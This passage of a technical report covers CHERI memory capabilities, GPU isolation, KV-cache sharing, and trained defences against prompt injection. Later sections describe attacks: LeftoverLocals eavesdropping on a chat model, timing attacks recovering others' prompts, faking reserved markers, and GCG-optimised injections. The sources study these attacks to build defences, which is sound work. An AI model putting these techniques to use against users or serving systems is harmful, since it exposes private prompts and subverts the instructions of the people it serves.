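An early version of CHERI stored bounds in full, which made each capability 256 bits long. The current format compresses the bounds by having them share their leading bits with the address. Their precision depends on the object's size, much as in floating-point arithmetic. A small object's bounds are exact to the byte, but the allocator may have to round up the size of a large one. Some C programs briefly move a pointer past the end of an array and back. The format allows this within limits, but the capability becomes invalid if the pointer moves too far for the processor to reconstruct the bounds.

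The validity bit prevents forgery. Memory has one for every 16 bytes, which adds 0.8% to storage, and no program can set it directly. The processor sets the bit when an instruction copies a valid capability into those 16 bytes. If an ordinary write later changes any of those bytes, the processor clears the bit. The bytes may still look like a pointer, but using them as one raises an exception.

A program can make a new capability only from one it already has, and the new one can never have wider bounds or more permissions. The startup software begins with capabilities for all of memory. It gives narrower ones to the kernel, the kernel gives narrower ones to each program, and the program's allocator makes one for each object. A component can therefore reach the memory that the capabilities in its registers cover, plus whatever it can reach through capabilities stored in that memory.

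### Lending a decoder 64 bytes

Suppose a browser has downloaded a picture into a 4,096-byte buffer at address 81,920, and a decoder needs to read a 64-byte colour table that starts 1,000 bytes into the buffer. The browser's capability covers addresses 81,920 to 86,015 and permits reading and writing. The browser copies this capability, moves the copy's address to 82,920, sets its length to 64 and removes permission to write. The new capability covers only addresses 82,920 to 82,983, and the browser passes it to the decoder in a register, like any other pointer. This takes a few instructions and doesn't involve the kernel or copy any of the picture. With page tables, the browser would have to share at least a whole page.

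If a bug makes the decoder read a 65th byte, at address 82,984, the processor raises an exception. An attacker who has taken over the decoder can't avoid this by editing the capability. Extending its length to 4,096 or overwriting its address in memory with a plain number makes it invalid. The processor can check the bounds while it calculates and translates the address, so the check need not delay the access.

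The WebP flaw of 2023 was a write past the end of a buffer. Davis (2026), in *Bringing memory safety to BSD with CHERI*, reports that CHERI reliably blocks it in Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. The developers who ported Chromium to CHERI had not known about the flaw and had not changed libwebp, the library that contained it. CHERI should also stop some attacks that get past memory tags. In one of the bugs Calif used against Apple's tags, the kernel treated a number as an address. This would fail on CHERI because a number has no validity bit.

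When CHERI blocks a write, the processor raises an exception, which normally ends the program. CHERI on its own therefore prevents the takeover but not the crash, and a malicious picture could still close the browser.

### Freed memory

As with MPX, checking a pointer's bounds doesn't show whether the object still exists. CheriBSD, a version of the FreeBSD operating system for CHERI processors, handles this in software by putting freed memory in quarantine. From time to time, it searches for capabilities that point to quarantined memory and clears their validity bits. The allocator can reuse the memory only after this search. The search is reliable because the validity bits distinguish real pointers from numbers that happen to resemble them. But it takes processor time, and quarantined memory is unavailable until it finishes.

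An old pointer still works until the search happens. It may reveal old data, but it can't reach a new object in the same place, because the allocator hasn't put one there yet.

Davis describes a test that includes this kind of error. DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran a contest in which AI systems looked for flaws and repaired them. For one challenge, the contest team added 14 memory errors to the NGINX web server. They didn't know about CHERI, so they can't have picked errors that suited it. One error was in a feature that doesn't exist on FreeBSD. Of the other 13, ten raise an exception on recent versions of CheriBSD. The remaining three use freed memory, and the program kept running without an immediate exception. Davis counts these as mitigated too, but only after studying the code for each, and one still leaked some information. CHERI's developers did this analysis themselves,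 so it is weaker evidence than an outside team's failed attack would be.

CHERI can also limit a pointer to a single field of an object. In the same test, this stopped an overflow from one field into another. AddressSanitizer would have missed that overflow if the attacker had chosen the input carefully.

### Crossing from one component to another

Bounds on pointers don't isolate the decoder if it can find the browser's capabilities in the processor's registers. Each switch between the browser and the decoder therefore has to replace one component's capabilities with the other's. Sealed capabilities make this possible. The holder of a sealed capability can only store it, pass it on or use it to call the component it belongs to, and can't modify it or read or write memory through it.

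Watson, Norton and colleagues, in *Fast Protection-Domain Crossing in the CHERI Capability-System Architecture*, built a version in which the browser would hold two sealed capabilities for the decoder, one for its code and one for its data. Both have the same type number, so nobody can combine one component's code with another's data. A call works like this:

1. The browser saves what it will need later, puts its arguments in registers, clears the argument registers it isn't using and executes a special call instruction.
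2. The processor checks that both capabilities are valid and sealed, that their types match, and that only the code capability permits execution.
3. A routine in the kernel checks that the browser isn't passing a pointer to its own stack, which the decoder could misuse. It then records where to return on a separate stack that neither component can alter.
4. The routine unseals the decoder's two capabilities, clears every register that doesn't hold an argument and starts the decoder at its fixed entry point.
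5. When the decoder finishes, the kernel clears every register that isn't needed for the result and restores the browser's capabilities from the protected stack.

The team tested this on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure. A call and return took about 500 cycles more than an ordinary function call, while calling a separate process took over 17,000 more, whether the data went through a pipe or shared memory. At 100,000 calls a second on a 3 GHz core, those extra cycles would take 1.7% of the core's time in the first case and 57% in the second.

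The 17,000 cycles were partly due to FreeBSD, since a request and reply in Liedtke's L3 kernel would have taken about as long as a CHERI call, though the machines are too different for a close comparison. CHERI's clearest advantage over a good microkernel is in sharing data. The team also ran the gzip compression program with its compression library in a sandbox. When the library was in a separate process, the added time grew with file size because the data had to move between processes. With CHERI, the added time stayed small and nearly constant because the program passed a capability for the data instead.

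Much of the crossing time went to precautions, as Li and colleagues later found on Intel servers too. Before Watson and colleagues improved the hardware, the fastest call and return took about 800 cycles. Checking the types in hardware saved 44 cycles, and an instruction that clears up to 16 registers at once saved 172. The kernel still needed seven instructions for each of ten argument registers to check for pointers to the caller's stack. Watson and colleagues estimated that doing the crossing entirely in hardware would save another 145 cycles, but would give up the protected stack that guarantees a safe return.

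### Morello

CHERI's speed on a modern processor was unknown until Arm built Morello, a four-core prototype chip released in 2022. Arm adapted the cores from Neoverse N1, an existing server design. *Initial measured performance results on Morello and ABI variations* compares the performance of SPECint 2006, a standard set of benchmark programs, when compiled with every pointer as a capability and when compiled as ordinary 64-bit Arm code. The researchers ran the programs on an FPGA copy of Morello, which let them alter the processor's design and measure the effect.

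| Processor design | Average slowdown (geometric mean) |
|---|---|
| Morello as built, with adapted code | 14.97% |
| Same, with one slow check avoided | 7.40% |
| Same, with a longer store queue as well | 5.70% |
| Estimate for a future optimised design | 1.8–3.0% |

For these tests, the researchers had the compiler use ordinary addresses for jumps to avoid a weakness in Morello's branch predictor, which predicts where a program will jump but not the bounds that will apply to the code there. Fully protected code on the real chip therefore probably runs more than 15% slower.

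About half of the 14.97% slowdown came from checking for exceptions that depended on the data being processed. The researchers think Arm's newer cores already avoid this delay. Arm had also sized the store queue, which holds writes waiting to reach the cache, for 64-bit pointers.

The estimate of 1.8 to 3.0% came from a different test, in which the researchers compiled ordinary Arm code with its pointers padded to 128 bits, so the programs used as much memory as CHERI programs but had none of the protection. This test measures the effect of larger pointers and assumes that good engineering can hide all other overhead. *Essential overheads*, another chapter of the same report, argues that pointer size is the main unavoidable overhead, because most of Morello's internal structures worked well without widening. The argument is reasonable, but nobody has yet built a fast processor that confirms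 the estimate.

Larger pointers affect some programs much more than others. A linked-list item might take 16 bytes, with 8 for a pointer and 8 for a number. With CHERI the pointer takes 16 bytes and has to start at a multiple of 16, so each item grows to 32 bytes and the cache holds half as many. In the earlier FPGA tests, programs that mostly followed lists and trees ran 46% slower on average with 256-bit capabilities. Programs with fewer pointers typically slowed by well under 10%.

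According to the report's *Caveats* chapter, SPECint covers a narrow range of work, and the researchers used its smaller "train" inputs because FPGAs are slow. With the full inputs on the real chip, CHERI's overhead was lower. The compiler was also immature. The researchers wanted to test larger applications next, especially systems that run JavaScript.

### A compartment for every library

When most programs start, system software called the run-time linker finds the libraries they use, which are stored as separate files, and connects the program's calls to them. CheriBSD's *Library compartmentalization* describes a version of the linker that puts every library in its own compartment, so developers don't have to decide where the boundaries go. Each library's file already lists the outside functions and variables it uses, and the linker gives the library capabilities for only those. It also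 places a short piece of code between libraries to manage each crossing.

*Library-based Compartmentalisation on CHERI* (Gao and Watson, 2023) presented an early version for Morello. By 2026 the system had grown to over 500 compartments in a single process for large applications such as Chromium, and over 10,000 across a whole desktop, according to *Efficient linkage-based compartmentalization on CHERI* (Gao, Baldwin and colleagues). Intel's protection keys allow 16, whereas CHERI has no fixed limit because it stores access rights in the pointers rather than in a table of domains.

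Separate processes could also provide hundreds of compartments, but they become slow when compartments share a lot of memory. *CHERI*, by Watson, Woodruff and colleagues, attributes part of this slowdown to the TLB. If 50 processes share a page, the TLB may need 50 entries for it. CHERI compartments in a single process can all use the same entry.

Gao and colleagues tested thousands of C and C++ programs with library compartments. Only V8, Chromium's JavaScript engine, needed source code changes, totalling fewer than 300 lines. V8 is unusual because it writes machine code while it runs and searches memory for objects to discard, and both are difficult when each library can access only part of the process.

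Those 300 lines don't include the work of porting V8 to CHERI. Davis reports changes to about 0.8% of V8's 2 million lines (roughly 16,000) and 0.045% of Chromium's other 27 million (roughly 12,000). By June 2026, the port had taken about 18 months of staff time and was close to working well enough for ordinary browsing. That is very little work for a program of this size, and far less than Google's Site Isolation required.

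CHERI would also help with the checks on returned values that programmers found hardest to write for RLBox. If a compromised decoder returns a false row number and the browser uses it to decide where to write pixels, the browser's pointer to the picture still has bounds. A write outside them would raise an exception instead of corrupting memory, but CHERI would not detect a false row number that keeps the write within them.

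The abstract by Gao and colleagues gives no timings. The university planned to publish the full report by 15 November 2026, with measurements on Morello and a commercial RISC-V processor.

### Escaping from a compartment

*A Security Analysis of CheriBSD and Morello Linux* (Guzairov, Potanin and colleagues, January 2026) showed that malicious code could escape compartments on both operating systems. The researchers assumed that an attacker already controlled one library and could call common system functions from it. Their attacks worked by finding capabilities that other software had left accessible, without forging any or breaking the processor's rules.

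The main tool was a recursive search. It starts from one capability, reads all the memory that capability covers, collects every valid capability it finds there, and repeats the process with each of those. If the compartment is sound, the search never reaches memory outside it.

| Where the attack looked for capabilities | Morello Linux | CheriBSD, with protections on |
|---|---|---|
| On a stack shared with other components | Worked | Blocked |
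| In the linker's own records | Worked | Worked |
| In recycled memory that nobody had cleared | Worked | Worked |
| Through old pointers to freed memory | Worked | Blocked |

CheriBSD blocked the first attack by giving each library its own stack, and the last by revoking pointers to freed memory. On Morello Linux, a test program sealed its secret data but left the capability that could unseal it on the stack, where the search found it.

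The attack on the linker used dlopen, a function that loads a library while a program is running. It returns a handle, which the program is supposed to pass back later without looking inside. On both systems, the handle was an ordinary pointer to the linker's internal record of the library. On CheriBSD, that record led to the records of every other loaded library, and from there to capabilities for their memory. In a demonstration on CheriBSD, a malicious library followed these records to a 2-megabyte region and found a private encryption key that the main program had created. The team had first used a debugger to learn which region to search.

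Guzairov and colleagues blame the operating systems, compilers and linkers, not the CHERI architecture. They suggest sealing the dlopen handle and clearing memory when a program frees it. Clearing would slow allocation, so speed measurements taken before such fixes may understate the overhead of secure compartments.

CheriBSD's developers designed their compartments for a different attacker, one who takes control of a harmless library such as libpng by getting it to open a malicious file. The dlopen attack is harder for this attacker, because a library that doesn't list dlopen among the functions it needs never receives a capability to call it. Someone who writes a malicious library can add dlopen to the list. Searching recycled memory is less difficult for CheriBSD's assumed attacker, because it requires only the ability to allocate memory, which most libraries have. According to Guzairov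 and colleagues, that attack doesn't work with snmalloc, another allocator for CheriBSD.

The developers don't claim that their compartments are secure. CheriBSD's manual page, *compartmentalization, c18n*, lists several known holes, including the dlopen problem and the ability of any compartment to read variables that belong to a thread's work in other compartments. The developers also warn there that a compartment with access to the function for opening files can open any file the process can, since CHERI controls access to memory, not to the disk. The July 2026 release made one of the protections for function calls permanent, but its notes still describe library compartments as "neither complete nor intended to be secure" (CheriBSD, 2026).

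Gao and colleagues therefore show that CHERI can divide existing software into many compartments with little porting, but not yet that those compartments hold against an attacker. The system software that hands out capabilities is part of the trusted computing base, and one careless pointer in it can expose most of a process's memory. A mistake inside one process can't normally expose another process's memory this way, because its pointers can reach only the memory its own page table maps. Watson, Woodruff and colleagues also acknowledged that compartments on one processor could still leak data through side channels in shared caches.

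### Microcontrollers first

The first commercial CHERI chips are microcontrollers, the small processors inside devices such as sensors and industrial controllers. Many of these have no MMU, so CHERI may be their only strong isolation. CHERIoT, a version of CHERI for such chips, reached version 1.0 in November 2025. CHERIoT Platform (2025) reports two processor designs that implement it and cover roughly the same range as Arm's microcontroller cores.

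SCI Semiconductor, a British company, used the CHERIoT Ibex core in its ICENI chips. The first were on their way back from the factory in November 2025, and SCI planned mass production for 2026. By September 2026 it had made its first devices and taken orders worth over £2 million, according to Today's Startup News' *SCI Semiconductor Raises £5M as Its Memory-Safe Chip Goes From Concept to* (2026). SCI also had £7.7 million in government contracts, so most of its business then came from governments.

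Larger processors are further behind. Codasip's X730 is the first commercial RISC-V core with CHERI that can run a full operating system, according to Gao and colleagues. Codasip licenses designs to chip makers, so the X730 reaches users only when one of them builds it into a chip. It is also a fairly simple core that executes instructions in order, unlike the fast cores in phones and servers.

Chip makers have also been waiting for a standard, which RISC-V International's *CHERI Ratification Plan* assigns to a task group. In May 2026 the specification was still a draft. Reviewers had asked for substantial changes earlier in the year, but RISC-V International now expected only limited ones. *Notable changes in the RISC-V CHERI specification since v0.9.7.1* lists new binary codes for CHERI's instructions and a rewritten mode for running old and new code together, so a chip or compiler that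 followed the earlier draft would need updating. By August 2026 the draft had reached version 0.9.9 but had still not been ratified. The changes by then were mostly clarifications, as *Release with small clarifications following v0.9.9-ar20260707* (2026) shows.

### Why phones and servers don't have it

The measured slowdown is one likely reason phone and server makers, who compete on speed, haven't adopted CHERI. Morello, the only fast processor with CHERI, ran about 15% slower on a standard benchmark, even with adapted code. The estimated slowdown for a better design is 2 or 3%, but that won't reassure manufacturers until someone builds one.

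Software is probably a bigger obstacle. CHERI changes the size of every pointer, so a program and its libraries must agree on the new layout. Older programs can run unprotected alongside recompiled ones, and Davis shows an ordinary version of Chromium on a desktop where the kernel and other applications use CHERI. Users can therefore switch gradually, but only recompiled programs get full protection. Memory tagging protects less but avoids this problem, so Apple could turn it on for its own software without waiting for other developers.

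Chip makers have little reason to add CHERI before the main software tools support it, and the maintainers of those tools have little reason to add support before the chips exist. MPX ran into the same problem even with Intel's backing. CHERI's compiler support was developed in a separate copy of LLVM, and Anderson, Clarke and colleagues proposed moving it into the main project in *Upstream target support for CHERI-enabled architectures*. The British government is also paying for a project to add CHERI support to standard FreeBSD, which aims to have it ready for version 16.0, due in December 2027 (CHERI Alliance, *New InnovateUK-funded project to merge CHERI support into FreeBSD*). By June 2026 the unfinished changes touched 746 files. Davis rates library compartments and the revocation of freed memory as the riskiest parts to adopt, and the project has left them until last.

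The early lead of microcontrollers fits this explanation. A company that makes an industrial controller usually has little software and compiles all of it itself, so it can switch to new pointers in one step. It may also care less about a small loss of speed, so their lead doesn't prove that software matters more. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which began to impose security duties on makers of connected products in September 2026, adds some pressure. FreeBSD 16 would give chip makers a standard operating system with CHERI support for phones and servers, but most of those machines run Linux or Apple's software.

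## Models sharing a GPU: partitions, encryption and shared caches

Most of a language model's computation runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips with thousands of small arithmetic units. A GPU has its own memory and page tables, so it needs its own isolation. GPUs are expensive, and a small model may use only part of one, so data centres often run several customers' programs on the same chip.

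### Time slices and fixed partitions

The simplest way to share a GPU is for programs to take turns, each running briefly before the GPU switches to the next. Each program has its own address space, like a process on an ordinary processor, and page tables keep the programs out of each other's memory. The programs still compete for the same arithmetic units. A comparison by NVIDIA, the largest GPU maker, gives a limit of ten virtual GPUs sharing its A100 chip in this way.

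NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature divides the chip into as many as seven instances. According to NVIDIA's *MIG User Guide*, each instance has its own processors, second-level cache banks and route to memory. A program therefore keeps its speed even if a neighbour constantly overfills its own cache. Separate cache banks should also prevent one customer from spying on another by timing the cache.

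Instances come only in fixed sizes, so a job may get more than it needs. *Flex-MIG* (Kim, Yeom and Kim, 2025) gives examples for an A100 with seven compute slices and 40 gigabytes of memory. A job that needs three slices and 15 gigabytes has to take an instance with four slices and 20 gigabytes. A job that needs five slices and 25 gigabytes has to take the whole GPU, which leaves 29% of the processors and 38% of the memory unused. With page tables, rounding up wastes less than one page, which is usually 4 kilobytes.

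Free slices can also be in the wrong places. MIG arranges them in a tree, so two neighbouring instances can merge only if they belong to the same branch, and a job can't combine instances on different GPUs. Changing the layout took 100 to 120 seconds in the team's tests, and their cluster software had to stop every job on the GPU first. Kim and colleagues instead split every GPU into the smallest instances and ran larger jobs across several of them, which let a cluster finish its work up to 17% sooner.

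### LeftoverLocals

Page tables cover a GPU's main memory, but each group of arithmetic units also has a small, fast scratch memory called local memory. In January 2024, the security company Trail of Bits disclosed in *LeftoverLocals* that some GPUs from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination did not clear this memory between programs. An attacker's program of fewer than ten lines could copy whatever the previous program had left there.

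The researchers used this to eavesdrop on a chat with a 7-billion-parameter model on an AMD graphics card. Each copy yielded about 5.5 megabytes, and one question to the model leaked about 181 megabytes in total. The attacker first identified the model from fragments of its weights, the numbers it had learned in training, and could then download the same public model. Next, the attacker looked for the input to the model's final layer, which was only 4 kilobytes and so fitted in local memory. Running the final layer on that input reproduced the model's answer, with occasional wrong or missing words. To make this easier, the researchers had replaced one of the chat program's routines with a more conventional version.

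The remedy is to wipe the memory, as a careful domain crossing wipes registers. Imagination had released a fix in December 2023, and Apple's A17 and M3 chips contained one, but an M2 MacBook Air still leaked when Trail of Bits retested it in January. Qualcomm had patched some devices, and AMD planned a protective mode for March 2024, according to TechRepublic's *Attackers Could Eavesdrop on AI Conversations on GPUs*. NVIDIA and Arm said their GPUs were unaffected. CERT/CC, which coordinated the disclosure, reports that tests did not find the flaw on NVIDIA devices. Earlier researchers had found similar leaks on NVIDIA GPUs, which may be why the company had already dealt with them.

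### Memory errors on GPUs

Programmers mostly write GPU code in variants of C++, so it has the same buffer overflows and uses of freed memory as code for ordinary processors. Singh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Standardized Evaluation of GPU Memory Safety with GMSBench*, wrote 149 small programs, each with one error, and ran them on three NVIDIA GPUs. In 134 of them the error visibly took effect, for example by corrupting a neighbouring object. NVIDIA's debugging tool memcheck caught 18 of the 144 errors they tested it on.

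Bounds checks could slow GPUs less than they slow ordinary processors. When one group of threads waits for memory, a GPU switches to another, so a slightly longer wait often makes no difference. *GPUArmor* (Ibn Ziad, Damani and colleagues, 2025), a paper by NVIDIA researchers, found that only about 6% of instructions in 28 GPU programs accessed main GPU memory. The programs also used a few large objects at a time, so a small cache, which MPX lacked, could hold the bounds in use. In simulation, GPUArmor's bounds checks slowed programs by 2.3%, and a tag-based version that needed no recompiling slowed them by 2.2%. GPUArmor stored one short record per object, whereas an earlier proposal put an 8-bit tag on every 16 bytes, which would use 5 of the 80 gigabytes of memory on NVIDIA's H100.

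CHERI's capabilities double the size of registers, which is a problem for a large GPU because it holds registers for more than 250,000 threads. In *CHERI-SIMT* (Naylor, Joannou and colleagues, 2026), a simple version needed 103% more register storage. But threads that run in step usually have pointers into the same object, so the GPU can store the bounds once for the whole group. This cut the extra storage to 14%, and the team expects compiler changes to reduce it to 7%. Test programs only needed recompiling and ran 1.6% slower, whereas versions in Rust with software bounds checks ran 34% slower. Cheng, Markettos and colleagues (2025) measured a similar slowdown of 1.4% for CHERI protection on other kinds of accelerator.

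The CHERI GPU used in this research has a single multiprocessor, the unit that runs groups of threads, while NVIDIA's largest A100-generation design has 128. Nobody yet knows how well the savings would carry over to a full chip.

### Hiding data from the machine's owner

Partitions separate customers' workloads, but whoever controls the hypervisor can still read everyone's data. Confidential computing aims to prevent this. With Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), the processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with keys the hypervisor never has. NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs extend this protection to the GPU.

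Before sending any data, the customer verifies what is running through a step called attestation. The processor and the GPU each produce a signed report that the customer can trace back to the manufacturer. The GPU releases its encryption keys only after these reports pass the checks. The virtual machine then encrypts the prompts, model weights and commands it sends to the GPU, and GPUs working together encrypt the data they exchange. The customer no longer has to trust the cloud company's hypervisor, but still has to trust Intel, NVIDIA and the software inside the virtual machine.

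In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026), who both work at the company Confidential.ai, ran the same models on the same machine with this protection on and off. The batch size in the table is the number of requests the server handled at once.

| Model | NVIDIA B200 GPUs | Batch size | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters, standard software | 1 | 16 | 34.4% |
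| Same | 1 | 64 | 38.9% |
| Nemotron-3-Super, 120 billion | 1 | 16 | 2.8% |
| Same | 1 | 64 | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion, patched software | 1 | 1 to 32 | under 1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion, patched software | 8 | 32 | 2.8 to 3.6% |

Part of the overhead is a fixed delay for each command. Sending a command to the GPU took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. In another test, a 9-billion-parameter model needed about 185 commands for each step, which produces one token (a word or part of a word) for every request in the batch. With eight requests in the batch, the protection added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5, making it 50% longer.

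A larger batch involves more arithmetic per step but roughly the same number of commands, so more work is done per crossing. If a step normally takes 15 milliseconds, the same delay adds only 15%. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same pattern on NVIDIA's H200, with high overhead for small batches and short inputs that fell as they grew. Software can also record a series of commands and send it as one. In a synthetic test, this cut the time for a protected step from 2.41 times the unprotected time to 1.04 times.

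Larger batches didn't help the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, because its slowdown came from waiting for tokens to be copied. The standard software normally copies out one step's tokens while the GPU computes the next step. With encryption on, the software waited for each copy to finish, so the GPU sat idle more often. Nemotron's design rules out this overlap even without encryption, so the waiting had little effect on it. Patches that moved the copying into the background removed nearly all of the slowdown for the 72-billion-parameter model. The 34 to 39% loss therefore came mainly from software written before encryption was a concern.

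Encrypting traffic between GPUs takes time for every byte, so larger batches don't reduce the relative overhead either. Encryption slowed these links by about 10 to 18%. Running MiniMax on four GPUs instead of eight reduced the traffic between them and cut the loss to 1.5%.

Protection also makes loading a model much slower. Asad and Grunseid measured transfers to the GPU at 3.5 gigabytes a second with protection and 51.6 without, so a 16-gigabyte model would take 4.6 seconds to load instead of 0.3. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) tested an H100 that had to keep swapping models in and out of memory, and it handled 45 to 70% more work without protection. An AI system made of several specialised models that take turns on one GPU would have the same problem.

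### The KV cache

A large model can fill several GPUs, so a chat service doesn't give each user a GPU partition or a virtual machine. Instead, one serving program processes many people's requests together. That program can read all of them, so its own code has to keep each user's data separate, and the encryption described above doesn't help with this.

To produce each new token, a language model uses the keys and values of every earlier token, which are two sets of numbers calculated in each of its layers. These don't change as the text grows, so the serving program stores them in a key-value (KV) cache. The model can then process the prompt once and add one token at a time without recalculating them.

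The program can also keep the cache after a request ends and reuse it for another request that begins with the same text. vLLM, a widely used serving program, stores the cache in blocks of 16 tokens. It labels each block using its tokens and the previous block's label, so two blocks match only if everything before them matches too. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) reports tests of an 8-billion-parameter model on an NVIDIA L40S GPU, in which reusing 1,024 tokens saved 68 milliseconds and reusing 4,096 saved about 300.

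Suppose an agent has five components that all use this model. Each one's prompt starts with the same 4,096 tokens of rules and documents, followed by 500 tokens of its own. Without reuse, the GPU processes 5 × 4,596 = 22,980 tokens. With reuse, it processes the shared part once and each private part separately, which makes 4,096 + 5 × 500 = 6,596 tokens, or 71% fewer. In general:

share saved = (n − 1) × s / (n × (s + u))

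Here n is the number of components, s the number of shared tokens, and u the number of tokens unique to each component.

The four reuses save about 1.2 seconds of GPU time. They also save about 260 trillion arithmetic operations, because a model does roughly two per parameter for each token. The shared text has to come first in each prompt, because if each prompt opened with the component's own role, none of the later blocks would match.

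Prefix reuse thus avoids much of the repeated processing that would otherwise be a drawback of dividing an agent into components. Each component keeps its own context window, and the components share only text that they were all meant to see.

### Reading prompts through timing

Reusing cached data makes a response arrive sooner, and other users can measure the difference. An attacker who knows how someone's prompt begins can try different continuations and see which one the server answers fastest. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists the published results of such attacks. One, PromptPeek, succeeded 95 to 99% of the time and needed 148 to 306 requests per token, or about 15,000 to 31,000 requests to recover 100 tokens. Another, Early Bird, succeeded 89% of the time with about 113 requests per token.

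*Governing the KV Cache* (2026) traces three of these attacks to one design choice in the serving programs, which calculated cache labels from the text alone. Users who sent the same text therefore got the same label. The usual remedy is to mix a secret value, called a salt, into the first label, so that requests with different salts never match, even if their text is identical.

Commercial services already limit cache reuse to a single organisation, workspace or account. But resellers and applications often serve many people through one account, and the model provider can't tell these people apart.

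Several researchers have proposed keeping a shared cache and delaying fast responses so that they look slow. Sun and Xiao showed that this fails because a fast request also shortens the wait for every request behind it in the queue. On an idle server, reusing 1,024 cached tokens made all 16 requests behind the fast request finish 68 to 69 milliseconds sooner. An attacker can therefore surround a test request with short requests of their own and time those instead.

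While the server handled recorded traffic at up to half its capacity, an attacker could tell from a single test whether a particular text of 256 tokens or more was in the cache. The attacker was at least 98 percentage points more likely to answer "yes" when the text was there than when it wasn't. Random delays would have to average 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per response to make the attack unreliable. However, the attacker must already have the exact text, and Sun and Xiao tested the attack on their own servers, not on a commercial service.

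They also proved that if a user can notice any benefit from text that other people's accounts put in the cache, that benefit reveals something about the text. If nothing leaks, only the provider can benefit from sharing the cache, for instance by using less energy. Faster hardware would not remove this conflict, so a provider has to decide which users may learn about each other's prompts.

### What separate caches cost

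Giving every user a separate cache makes responses slower to start. Chu and colleagues found that the time to the first token rose by 2.3 to 8.9% for a 13-billion-parameter model and by 8.3 to 38.9% for one with 70 billion. The slowdown depends on how much text users have in common. In three collections of prompts, reuse between users covered 9%, 25% and 63% of the text. An application that gives every user the same long instructions would slow down the most.

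SafeKV instead separates text by sensitivity. It treats each new block as private until a series of filters and language models classifies it as safe to share, and makes it private again if the pattern of use looks like an attack. SafeKV reduced the added delay by up to 40.58% compared with fully separate caches, and handled up to 2.66 times as many requests. Attackers still got a usable timing signal in up to 6% of the trials.

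Sharing harmless text can also reveal something private. Sun and Xiao point out that if a system fetches a public medical article to answer a question, the article's presence in the cache reveals the subject of the question. They recommend a separate salt for each group of users or components that trust one another. The application has to choose those groups, because the model provider doesn't know which ones trust one another.

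*Governing the KV Cache* proposes a compromise, applying the salt only from the point where a request differs from a shared template. Five components could then reuse their common rules but not one another's private text. An attacker could still learn that someone was using the template, but this does little harm if the template is public.

### Passing the cache instead of text

AI components normally send each other text. The sender generates it one token at a time and the receiver then has to process it, even though the sender's KV cache already represents the same content. Several research groups have tried sending the cache itself, and *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey, lists nine methods for doing so.

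Copies of the same model can share a cache fairly simply. *Agent Primitives* (2026) attaches the sender's cache to the receiver's in each layer and renumbers the positions so that the two form one continuous text. The receiver then continues as if it had processed everything the sender processed. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) explains that different models generally need a translation step because they represent text differently.

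*Cache-to-Cache* (2025) trains a small network to translate one model's cache for another. Answers were about 3 to 5% more accurate than when the models exchanged text, and arrived 2.5 times as fast on average. But this kind of method needs a translator for each pair of models, so ten models could need 90 translators if each direction requires its own. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) avoids the training and reports that the receiving model produced its first token up to 12.2 times sooner than with text.

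These methods make crossings much faster but limit what can be checked at the boundary. If components exchange text, a filter can read each message, limit its length, reject anything that isn't, say, a date, and keep a log that people can read. A KV cache is a large array of numbers. A filter can confirm which component sent it and whether it has the right size, but can't easily interpret the numbers. Programmers using RLBox could write checks on what an image decoder returned, but nobody can yet write such checks for the contents of a KV cache.

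A cache also carries more than a message does. Suppose a component reads a password in an email and a prompt injection in a web page, then passes on its whole cache. The receiver gets both, even if the sender would have written only "the meeting is at three". Deleting the entries for the password isn't enough, because the model calculated the entries for later tokens partly from the earlier ones. Drexler's safety argument relied on controlling what information each component has, and passing on whole caches gives up much of that control.

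A trusted component could inspect the original text and recalculate the cache from it, but that would use up much of the time the transfer saved. It also wouldn't work for intermediate results that the sender never output as text. Asking another model to describe the cache is risky too, since that model would be exposed to the same injected instructions.

Developers could allow cache transfers among components that trust each other and require text everywhere else. The text-only boundaries would then seem slow, which would give developers a reason to remove them. *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) reports that multi-agent systems in use still communicate only in natural language, so few developers have had to make that choice yet.

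## Marking data as data inside a language model

A filter can check the text that one component sends another, but whatever gets through still enters the receiving model's context window alongside its instructions. The model first looks up each token's embedding, a list of often thousands of numbers that represents the token. The word "delete" gets the same embedding whether the user typed it or it came from a web page. Then, in layer after layer, an operation called attention lets each token draw information from the tokens before it. This standard design processes instructions and data in the same way.

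*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) points out that old telephone networks had a similar weakness. A payphone signalled that the caller had hung up by sending a 2,600 Hz tone over the same line as the voice. A toy whistle from a cereal box made the same tone, so callers could use it to call for free. Phone companies eventually moved the signals to a separate channel. A language model can't keep instructions and data separate all the way through, because it has to combine the request with the email to summarise it. Researchers have therefore tried to mark the data and teach the model what the mark means.

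### Reserved markers

In StruQ, the program around the model marks the start of the instruction, the data and the response with reserved tokens. It deletes any copies of these markers from the data, repeating until none remain, because deleting one copy can join up the pieces of another. This stops an email from using the real markers to fake the end of one request and the start of the next, an attack that worked 96% of the time on undefended models.

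The markers have no effect until a model is trained to use them. Chen, Piet and colleagues fine-tuned (trained further) two models, Llama-7B and Mistral-7B. Most of the examples were ordinary, but in the rest the data contained an extra instruction that the model was trained to ignore.

They then tried to make the models print "Hacked!" in 208 tasks. Hand-written attacks succeeded at most 2% of the time. Attacks optimised by computer for each task succeeded far more often. One of these, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses the model's weights to search for a string of nonsense tokens that makes the model print the word. It succeeded 58% of the time on Llama and 56% on Mistral. The defence barely affected the quality of ordinary answers.

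Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, kept the markers and changed the training. StruQ's examples had shown the model only the right answer. SecAlign also shows it the wrong one, which is the answer to the injected instruction, and trains it to minimise this quantity:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(right) / p₀(right)) − log(p(wrong) / p₀(wrong))])

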